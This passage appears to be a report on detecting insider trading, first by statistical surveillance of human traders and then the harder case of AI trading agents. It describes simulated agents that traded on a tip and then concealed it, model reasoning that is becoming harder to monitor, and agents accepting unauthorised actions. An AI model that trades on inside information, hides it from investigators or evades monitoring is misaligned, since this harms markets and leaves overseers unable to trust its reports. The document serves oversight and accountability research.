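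The 41.1% figure could be higher or lower than the true share of takeovers with insider dealing. It could be too high because journalists and analysts sometimes guess the target correctly, and because any test of this kind flags some takeovers by chance. It could be too low because the test misses insiders who bought earlier or whose orders were too small to move the price. The statistic is therefore more useful for spotting changes from year to year than for measuring how common insider dealing is.

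Two other FCA measures give much lower figures. In 2025, trading volume rose abnormally before 154 of 1,898 potentially price-sensitive announcements, or 8.1%. The third measure counts trading as potentially anomalous if someone who doesn't usually trade a share bets heavily in the right direction and makes a significant profit. This made up 5.5% of trading before major price-moving news in 2025. Only 0.5% of all trading took place in those periods, so the potentially anomalous part was about 0.03% of the total.

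### Comparing investors with their own past

A regulator with trade reports can check whether a particular investor traded out of character, which the market-wide tests can't do. Mazzarisi, Ravagnani and colleagues developed a method for this with Consob, Italy's markets regulator, and describe it in *A machine learning approach to support decision in insider trading detection* (2024). Their data covered every trade in 286 Italian shares from January 2019 to September 2021, by about 2.25 million anonymised investors. They tested the method on five takeover bids.

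For each investor and each month, the method calculates three numbers:

- **Net buying** is the value of the shares bought minus the value of those sold, divided by the investor's largest monthly figure in the period.
- **Concentration** is the share of the investor's total trading that took place in this one company.
- **Exposure** is the largest position the investor held that month, divided by the largest they held in any month of the period.

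An investor who put everything into a takeover target, and had never bought so much of it before, would score (1, 1, 1). Suppose another investor bought €100,000 of the target's shares in one month and sold them all for the same amount in the next. If this investor later bought €50,000 of the target's shares and traded €150,000 of other shares in the same month, the score would be (0.5, 0.25, 0.5).

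An algorithm called k-means then sorts the investors into *K* groups with similar numbers. It places *K* centre points, assigns each investor to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle. This makes the following sum as small as it can, although it may not find the best possible grouping:

Σ over groups *k*, Σ over investors *i* in group *k*, of ‖*x*ᵢ − *c*ₖ‖²

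Here *x*ᵢ is the investor's three numbers and *c*ₖ is the centre of the group. The researchers repeated this for each month-long window, moving forward a week at a time. Their suspects were the investors who first appeared in the group nearest (1, 1, 1) just before the bid. Comparing groups also helps to exclude innocent changes, because many similar investors may have reacted to the same public rumour.

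Each suspect then gets a score of e^(−*d*), where *d* is the distance from (1, 1, 1). The second investor in the example would score about 0.36.

The main test was the bid for Industria Macchine Automatiche (IMA), a machinery maker, on July 28, 2020. The method found 303 suspects, 237 of whom had not traded IMA earlier in the period. Anyone who trades a share for the first time automatically sets a personal record, which helps explain why 224 suspects had the maximum score. The researchers had to rank these suspects by the number of shares they bought. The top suspect, a company or other organisation, had bought 52,000 shares, for an expected profit of about €444,000.

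Mazzarisi and colleagues can't say how many of the 303 suspects were insiders, because they had no list of proven offenders to check against. Consob had already examined all five takeovers by conventional means, so it could privately compare the method's suspects with its own case files and publish only the error rates. That would be more informative than any further test without known cases.

### Finding traders who act together

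Insiders often tip off friends or relatives, who may then buy on the same days. The same study looks for such groups by counting the days on which two investors both bought. If one bought on *a* of *T* trading days and the other on *b*, the probability that they would share at least *k* days by chance is:

P(*X* ≥ *k*) = Σ from *x* = *k* of C(*a*, *x*) · C(*T* − *a*, *b* − *x*) / C(*T*, *b*)

C(*a*, *x*) is the number of ways to choose *x* days out of *a*. Suppose two investors each bought IMA shares on eight of the 541 days in the data, and four of those days were the same. The probability of at least that much overlap by chance is about one in 740,000.

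That result is not conclusive, because the researchers compared 4,844 investors with one another in several ways, which took about 106 million tests. At the usual 1% threshold, chance alone could link about a million pairs. They therefore tried a much stricter threshold of about one in ten billion, which these two investors would meet only if they shared six of their eight days. A more lenient method allowed probabilities of up to about one in 3,000.

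With the strict threshold, 1,662 investors belonged to groups that were buying almost exclusively in the month before the bid. With the lenient one, the groups merged and none fit that pattern. Most of the 1,662 are a false lead, because 1,635 of them were in one very large group, made up almost entirely of households, and the same manager probably ran their portfolios. The other 27 were in small groups, often pairs, with average expected profits ranging from €40 to almost €1.6 million.

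Only four investors were on both lists of suspects. Two of them were organisations that traded in step with each other and stood to make about €278,000 and €241,000. The researchers consider the small overlap a strength because the methods are designed to detect different behaviour. That is plausible, but the lists from two unreliable methods would also overlap little, and without known insiders there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

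The method may be more useful once an investigator has a suspect. When the researchers started from the 303 and looked for investors who had traded in step with them, they found several more who had bought before the bid.

*Needles in a haystack* examines the trades that US executives and directors have to disclose. It looks for insiders who repeatedly buy and sell at similar times, which may mean that they share information. Insiders who hide their trades would not appear in those disclosures.

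### Looking for anomalies without a profile

The three numbers in the Consob study reflect what investigators expect an insider to do. Ravagnani, Lillo and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensionality reduction techniques to support insider trading detection*, let the data determine what is unusual. Their method compresses each investor's daily holdings of a share into a few numbers that capture common patterns, and then rebuilds the daily record from them. Ordinary investors are easy to rebuild, so a large error suggests unusual behaviour:

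error = |actual holding − rebuilt holding|

For IMA, the researchers compressed 149 days of holdings into 16 numbers for each of 13,225 investors, then measured the error in rebuilding the holdings from those numbers. They looked for investors who had large errors in the month before the bid and had bought more than they sold. They excluded investors who stood out on the same day as many others, unless those investors had traded on only a few days. More than 1,300 investors, for example, had their largest error on April 17, 2020, when the price jumped 7.4%, and were probably just reacting to the jump.

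It still flagged 1,246 people, or more than 9% of those who traded, so only the top of the list would be useful in practice. Of its 150 leading suspects, 148 also appeared on the list from a simplified version of the k-means method. For the biotech company MolMed, the two methods agreed on only 60 of the top 150, which Ravagnani and colleagues attribute to the choice of investigation period. Agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, since both methods look for people who suddenly bought before a bid and could make the same mistakes.

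### An isolation forest on basketball bets

Another common method, the isolation forest, measures how easy it is to separate one record from the rest. Imagine a table with a row for each trader. The algorithm picks a column at random, such as the account's age, and splits the table at a random value. It continues splitting until each row is alone or it reaches a set limit. Unusual rows tend to end up alone after a few splits. The algorithm builds many such "trees" and calculates:

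score = 2^(−*h*/*c*)

Here *h* is the average number of splits needed to isolate the row, and *c* is the number expected for a typical row, which is about 10.2 when each tree uses 256 rows. A row that takes four splits on average scores 0.76, while a typical row scores 0.5.

In a UCLA master's thesis, *An Empirical Analysis of Arbitrage and Insider Trading on Polymarket NBA Markets*, Yang (2026) tested this method on bets on the winners of 176 basketball games in February and March 2026. An insider here might be someone who knows that a star player is injured. The data had 35,488 rows, each showing one wallet's activity in one market, and included only wallets that had risked more than $1,000 on the game. The model used six features, including the wallet's age, the number of markets it had traded, and the size of its bet compared with its usual bets, but not the result of the game.

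No list of proven insiders exists for these games either, so Yang created a substitute. A row counted as a "pseudo-insider" if its profit was in the top 5%, its return was at least 60%, and at least 90% of its trading was on one side. This produced 462 pseudo-insiders, or 1.3% of the rows. The table shows how many of them the model found when it flagged different shares of the data:

| Share flagged | Rows flagged | Pseudo-insiders found | Flags that were right | Pseudo-insiders caught |
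|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 178 | 18 | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| 1% | 356 | 33 | 9.3% | 7.1% |
| 2% | 711 | 51 | 7.2% | 11.0% |
| 5% | 1,777 | 94 | 5.3% | 20.3% |

Yang chose the 1% threshold. Picking 356 rows at random would have found about five pseudo-insiders. The model found about seven times as many, but it still missed 93% of all the pseudo-insiders.

Bots explain much of this failure. The model mostly flagged wallets that had traded in thousands of markets, because those were the most unusual accounts on the platform, and the pseudo-insiders looked ordinary by comparison. For the 33 pseudo-insiders it did catch, the median bet was more than 300,000 times the wallet's past average, compared with about three times for those it missed. A ratio that high is presumably possible only for wallets that had barely traded before. Yang recommends removing the bots before running the model.

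Even the 9.3% is hard to interpret, because the labels measure success rather than access to inside information. A basketball fan who made one large, lucky bet on an underdog could count as a pseudo-insider, while a real insider whose team unexpectedly lost would not. Yang argues that luck can't explain why nearly half of the pseudo-insider wallets appear more than once, but skilled forecasters would also win repeatedly.

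### Why most alerts are false

A detector can be very accurate and still be wrong most of the time, because insiders are rare. Suppose a regulator checks 1,000,000 combinations of a trader and an event, of which 1,000 involve insider trading. Its software catches 80% of the insiders and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 800 | 200 |
| Others | 9,990 | 989,010 |

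Only 800 of the 10,790 alerts are right, or about 7%. In general, if *p* is the share of insiders, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

share of alerts that are right = *pd* / [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Catching more insiders would hardly improve the accuracy of the alerts. Even if the software caught every insider, only 9% of its alerts would be right. Reducing false alarms would help far more, but the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.08% before half of the alerts were right. At an hour per alert, one analyst would need about six years to review all 10,790.

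A second test can reduce the workload. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, both tests would flag 640 insiders and about 100 other traders, so 86% of the remaining alerts would be right. But 360 insiders would escape instead of 200. In practice, the tests' errors are not independent. A newspaper rumour about Birch could make innocent investors buy suddenly, heavily and on the same day, which would set off several tests at once.

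An alert is enough to open an investigation but not to settle whether someone traded on inside information. The most useful next step is usually to look for a different kind of evidence, such as a record of a phone call between the trader and someone on the deal team.

### How much goes undetected

Undetected insider trades can't be counted directly, so researchers estimate their number with statistical models. *Needles in a haystack* cites an estimate that company insiders trade illegally before one in five mergers and one in 20 earnings announcements.

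As a rough comparison, if insiders had traded before one in 20 of the 1,898 UK announcements that the FCA examined in 2025, there would have been about 95 cases. The FCA opened three market-abuse operations in the year to March 2026. The one-in-20 rate may not apply to the UK or to other kinds of announcement, and an operation can cover several trades, but the rate would have to be much too high for the FCA to be catching most insiders.

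### Searching public blockchains

Researchers studying individual stock traders usually need a regulator's help, but anyone can examine trades on Polymarket. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) summarises the largest such study, in which Gómez-Cram and colleagues analysed 1.72 million accounts and $13.76 billion of trading. They tested whether each account's record was better than chance by comparing it with the results of betting in random directions. About 3% of accounts did most of the trading that moved prices towards the right answer, and 1,950 were candidates for trading on nonpublic information. Macey and Enriques cited fewer than 1,000 flagged accounts out of a similar total, so the count depends heavily on the definition used.

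Tests of an account's record work best for people who bet often, but an insider may have only one secret to trade on. According to *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026), prosecutors charged Van Dyke, the soldier accused of betting on the raid in Venezuela, over 13 trades. If all 1.72 million accounts had made 13 independent bets at even odds, about 210 would have won all 13 by luck. Bets on the same raid are closer to a single bet than to 13, so his record would be even weaker evidence.

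Surveillance may work better if it looks for suspicious markets first and suspicious accounts second. *ForesightFlow* (2026) proposes a score for how much information leaked into a market before the news. It describes six new wallets that bought "yes" shares for as little as ten cents in the hours before the US-Israeli strike on Iran in February 2026 and made about $1.2 million. The wallets had no history to test, but six new accounts making the same unlikely bet within hours is suspicious in itself. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* reports that 87.5% of documented insider cases involved contracts on whether something would happen by a certain date, so a regulator could start with those.

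Public records also have gaps. *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (2026) tried to examine who had bet on a conflict with Iran, but the public index it used had only captured trades from around the time the contracts settled, and not the earlier ones, which would have been the most revealing. Even a complete record would identify traders only by wallet address. To identify a wallet's owner, investigators usually need help from a company that knows who the owner is, such as the exchange where the owner bought the cryptocurrency.

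### Regulators' own AI tools

Regulators have published little about how they use AI to detect insider trading. Michael Selig, the CFTC's chair, said in 2026 that the agency was building AI to police markets (Law360, *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*). No public test of its accuracy appears to exist. The FCA says that combining and analysing data from several sources helped it identify 30 suspected unregistered crypto brokers, but that is a different problem from detecting insider trading.

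Consob has been the most open about its methods, describing both a search for investors who change their behaviour and a search for groups that trade together. Both were proofs of concept, and according to the 2024 papers, Consob did not use them in its investigations. Each search took less than an hour on an ordinary computer, even for the largest companies, so Mazzarisi and colleagues suggest that a regulator could run both daily as an early warning. But the regulator would not know which companies were about to receive a bid, so daily searches would probably produce many more false alarms.

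Companies also sell AI surveillance to banks and investment firms, which know more than a regulator about what their employees have seen. *AI surveillance tool brings prediction markets under compliance watch* (Cohen, 2026) describes a MyComplianceOffice product that reviews an employee's messages, trades and exposure to inside information together, and now covers prediction markets. This could speed up the search for a link between a trader and a source. The company's product director told Cohen that insider trading "drops hugely" once firms start monitoring their employees' trades, but the company has an interest in saying so, and employees may have moved their trading to accounts that their employer can't see.

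## Where detection falls short for AI agents

Surveillance software can flag a well-timed trade without information about who or what decided on it. Investigators then have to show that the trader had inside information, and most of the evidence they look for is the kind a human trader leaves. Suppose that after Alder announces its bid, an alert leads them to the 20,000 Birch shares that the bank's agent bought.

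### The usual evidence when an agent traded

When the suspect is a person, investigators look for a personal link to someone on the deal, such as a shared employer or address. An agent's only links are the files and messages it could reach, and there may be too many of these to be useful. If its login opens the files of 200 deals, it has a link to all 200 targets, whichever one's shares it buys. The firm may not know why the agent has that access. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), a practitioner's account of agents in regulated finance, describes access rights that no job description could justify. The agents ran on service accounts, which are logins for software, but the review process was designed as if every user were an employee with defined duties. Investigators therefore need to know which files the agent actually opened.

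An AI agent may leave no messages or calls to examine. The surveillance product that Cohen describes matches employees' chats on Slack and Telegram with their prediction-market trades. An agent that found the Lantern memo through a document search never chatted with a person about it. It may have exchanged messages with other agents, but a bank that archives its bankers' chats may not archive those. If the messages survive, they could be better evidence than a phone record, which shows only that two people spoke.

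A sudden change in an agent's trading is also harder to interpret. Consob's method gives its highest score to an investor who puts everything into one takeover target for the first time. If the agent traded $80 million of shares that month, the roughly $800,000 of Birch shares made up only 1% of its trading, and its score would be about 0.37 instead of 1, even if it had never bought Birch before. A human manager with the same portfolio would get the same score. But an agent's habits can change overnight for innocent reasons, such as a new prompt or a vendor's update to the model, and a newly launched agent has no trading history to compare against.

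Prosecutors like to show a motive, such as gambling debts or a promised share of the profit. An agent's closest equivalent is the goal in its instructions. Nearly every firm wants its portfolio agent to make money, so that goal doesn't distinguish an insider trade from any other. But the instructions are in writing, and an unusual one could incriminate its author.

People sometimes confess in return for a lighter sentence and name whoever tipped them off. Prosecutors have nothing to offer an AI agent, and it may give a different answer each time they ask. In simulations, most agents that traded on a tip concealed it. Even an admission wouldn't prove that the agent traded on the tip, because models sometimes cite information that didn't affect their answer.

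### What written reasoning reveals

Investigators may also have the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it wrote before it placed the order. Ren and colleagues rank an agent's own account, including this reasoning, as the weakest of five kinds of evidence. The other four are the firm's internal records, reruns and stress tests, inspection of the model's internal activity, and confirmation from outsiders such as a broker or an exchange.

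*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) measured how often models' reasoning mentions what swayed them. Young gave 12 downloadable models 498 multiple-choice questions and added hints at the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint 39.7% to 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Some hints presented the answer as unethically obtained information, the closest parallel to an inside tip. The models acknowledged these more often than hints about which answer the user preferred (53.9%).

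A keyword search found such acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Keyword searches are crude, but the gap is large. A bank that kept its agent's report on the Birch trade and discarded the reasoning could lose much of the useful evidence.

Even reasoning that looks sound may have little to do with the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 leading models by deleting one sentence at a time from their reasoning and checking whether the answer changed. For general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the sentences were necessary. The share was higher for some models trained specifically to reason, at least on mathematics. One of the tasks was to judge whether a text was positive or negative, much as a trading agent does with a headline.

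Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, defend explanations. They asked 18 models to answer questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain their answers. Other models then predicted how each one would answer a slightly different case, first without its explanation and then with it. The researchers calculated:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

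If the predictions were right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the explanation would have removed a quarter of the errors, a gain of 25%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations contained some information about how it decided. But 5% to 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. Investigators can therefore use an explanation as a lead and test it by rerunning the agent's decision, but the explanation can't prove or disprove that the memo caused the trade.

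Models' written reasoning also seems to be getting less informative. In March 2026, OpenAI found that this reasoning was generally easy to interpret and monitor. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concluded that reasoning will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, which found less incriminating information in the model's reasoning than in earlier models' reasoning. In December, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

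A bank can't easily choose a model based on how faithful its reasoning is. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of tests for this.

### Gaps in orders, accounts and wallets

When an algorithm inside an investment firm makes an investment decision, the firm must identify the algorithm by a code in its EU transaction report. But each firm invents its own codes, so a regulator can't tell from them that agents at ten firms run on the same model. The code also doesn't show whether somebody has rewritten the agent's prompt. If a retail customer's own agent sends an order through a broker, the report identifies the customer but not the agent.

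The main US audit trail appears to have no equivalent code to identify the algorithm that chose an investment. Futures orders on CME, the Chicago exchange, carry a tag showing whether they were entered manually or automatically, but the tag doesn't distinguish an AI agent from a conventional trading algorithm.

Regulated brokers at least verify who owns each account, but anyone can create a crypto wallet without such a check and give an agent control of it. A second review called *SoK*, on agents that make payments, asks who the "customer" is when an agent controls a wallet and trades independently. Even if an exchange reveals who funded the wallet, somebody else may have set the agent's goal. AFM warns that ownership could become even harder to trace if agents create other agents.

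Evidence may also be split between regulators. An agent that read the Lantern memo might buy Birch shares, which the SEC oversees, and contracts on a prediction market, which the CFTC oversees. Both could profit from the bid, so the agent might buy both without trying to hide anything. Each regulator would see only part of the trading unless they combined their data. The bank could see the full pattern more easily because it can collect all of its own agent's orders. Haque (2026), in *Trading desks urged to bolster cross-market surveillance*, reports calls for firms to do more of this and suggests AI could help.

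Investigators may find misleading links between customers when many of them use the same agent. Agents that use the same model, news feed and popular prompt may buy on the same days, so the Consob study's search for groups could link customers who have never met. The households in the study's largest group were probably linked just as innocently, by a shared portfolio manager.

Gong notes that many institutions already rely on the same providers of models and data. It is unclear how often this leads agents to trade alike. Ren and colleagues cite a simulation in which similar prompts produced similar trading, but they also cite Federal Reserve experiments in which agents followed the crowd less than people did. Investigators could discount innocent links between accounts if they knew which model each account used, but ordinary trading records don't include this.

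AI monitors don't yet make up for missing identities. In ReguSim, an experiment also described by Ren and colleagues, language models looked for misconduct by trading agents whose names revealed their roles. Removing the names lowered the monitors' F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, by 8 to 18 points. A simple statistical detector did better than the language models.

### What complete records would make possible

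Agents could also be easier to investigate than people, because their software can keep a time-stamped copy of everything they read, which no human trader does. Investigators would learn more from a log showing that the agent opened the Lantern memo before it ordered Birch shares than from any phone record, and they could then rerun the decision without the memo.

Blockchains keep a public record of trades. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that they can also give agents persistent identifiers, although designers would have to build in identity and accountability from the start. Such an identifier would show that the same agent made two trades, but not who runs the agent or what it had read.

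Ren and colleagues list five things that a reviewer needs to reconstruct a decision: time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, a link from the order to its purpose, the model's version and settings, and any human intervention. None of the studies they reviewed records more than three of these. An insider-trading investigator would also need the agent's saved notes, its messages to other agents, and labels showing which documents were confidential. The firm must keep all these records where the agent can't change them, because a log that the agent can edit is no more reliable than the agent's own explanation.

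Even with complete records, rerunning an agent may not reproduce its original decision. Ren and colleagues cite a study that reran agents more than 4,700 times on identical inputs. Leading models repeated their decisions 50% to 96% of the time, while small models were almost perfectly consistent but only 20% to 42% accurate. Investigators would also need the original model, which the vendor may have withdrawn before a case reaches court.

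Present rules clearly require only some of these records:

| Record | Do present rules require it? |
|---|---|
| Orders and trades | Yes, in the US and the EU |
| Changes to the trading software | EU investment firms must record material changes, but a vendor may update a model without telling them |
| Prompts, documents read, saved notes and reasoning | Unclear |
| A working copy of the original model | No rule appears to require the vendor to keep one |

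US brokers must store electronic records in a form nobody can overwrite, or keep an audit trail that can restore anything changed or deleted. This rule covers the firm's books, but Ren and colleagues conclude that it doesn't settle whether an agent's prompts, memory and reasoning belong in them. The EU AI Act's requirement to keep automatic logs for at least six months applies only to high-risk systems, which probably don't include trading agents.

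The EU's detailed rules on algorithmic trading may go further. AFM reads them as requiring firms to be able to reconstruct trading decisions. A firm could hardly do that for an agent without knowing what the agent had read, so a supervisor could argue that EU firms must already keep records of what their agents read.

### Proposals and their costs

AFM proposes that every agent able to submit, change, route or cancel orders should have a "sponsor-of-record", a person or company that answers for it. If that agent creates another, the new agent would inherit its regulatory status. This would link each order to its operator, and it should cost little at regulated brokers, which already verify their customers. It would help less with a crypto wallet whose owner never registers, and it wouldn't show what information the agent had.

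Wang and Saxena describe a technical counterpart to this proposal, in which an agent carries proof of whom it acts for. The system would build on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another. The proof would help when trouble spreads between firms and nobody knows whose agent started it, but every venue would have to check the same kind of credential.

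*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) offers a way to trace agents without registering them all. An authorised investigator exposes the agent to a "canary", a distinctive piece of content, and the vendor that hosts the agent's model searches customers' sessions for traces of it. This can reveal the agent's session and the account behind it. The method works only for vendor-hosted models. The agent must also read the canary, so the method probably couldn't identify an agent that made one suspicious trade and then stopped.

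Mandatory decision logs would help most in a case like Birch. AFM suggests documenting at least model versions, retraining, changes to the model's objective and human interventions. That would help explain why an agent's behavior changed, but the list doesn't include the documents the agent read, which matter most in an insider-trading case. Storing a year of logs would cost a few dollars a month. An agent that made 1,000 decisions a day, with 400 kilobytes per log entry, would fill about 100 gigabytes in 250 trading days. Protecting the secrets in the logs and paying people to review them would cost far more. Ren and colleagues suggest that a second AI agent could do the first review, using only records it can't change, with a person signing off on its findings.

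They also describe a design that creates part of the record automatically. The agent can only propose a trade, and ordinary software checks the agent's mandate and approvals before issuing permission for that one order. In a small test, an agent without this check accepted all 36 unauthorised actions that the researchers attempted, and one with rules in its prompt accepted 20. The separate check blocked all 36 and allowed all eight legitimate orders. The resulting record shows who authorised an order, but not why the agent proposed it.

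Testing before deployment would prevent some illegal trades, but it adds little evidence about the ones that still happen. A failed test could help prove that a manager who launched the agent anyway was reckless. EU investment firms already have to test trading algorithms, but small changes in wording can greatly change how an agent responds to a tip, so a firm would have to test many versions of a scenario. It would also have to repeat the tests whenever the model or prompt changed, which would delay updates.

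Firms could also test whether a model's reasoning is informative enough to monitor. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues that advances in AI must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise it. For a bank, that might mean choosing a less capable model whose reasoning is easier to monitor.

If stricter liability made a bank answerable for its agent's trades whatever its staff knew, the SEC wouldn't have to prove a guilty state of mind, such as a manager's recklessness. It would still have to show that the agent had the inside information, so the reform would depend on logs. Stricter liability might also give banks a reason to keep fewer logs, because a detailed log could establish their liability. Lawmakers could counter this with a legal presumption that the agent had the information if the bank couldn't produce its log.

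The other drawback of stricter liability is that firms would pay for some trades that no reasonable precaution could have prevented. Lawmakers would also have to decide who pays. AFM would place responsibility on those who "design, deploy, operate, supervise or otherwise benefit from the agent's activities", which could include the developer, the bank and its client.

The AFM presented its ideas in April 2026 as a basis for debate, not as binding rules. It plans a structured dialogue with the industry and intends to align its approach with those of European regulators and international standard-setters. Firms with well-governed AI could expect more predictable and proportionate supervision, while opaque systems would get closer scrutiny.

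Ren and colleagues show that other authorities have mostly extended existing duties or studied wider risks. In February, ESMA confirmed that firms are fully responsible for algorithms they buy from others. The Bank of England is working with foreign counterparts to simulate whether agents would all trade the same way in a crisis. In the US, FINRA expects testing, monitoring and human oversight. IOSCO, the international body for securities regulators, warned in a 2025 consultation about dependence on a few model providers. None of the supervisory texts that Ren and colleagues reviewed prescribes a format for agents' records or explains how an examiner should check an agent's account of its own decisions.
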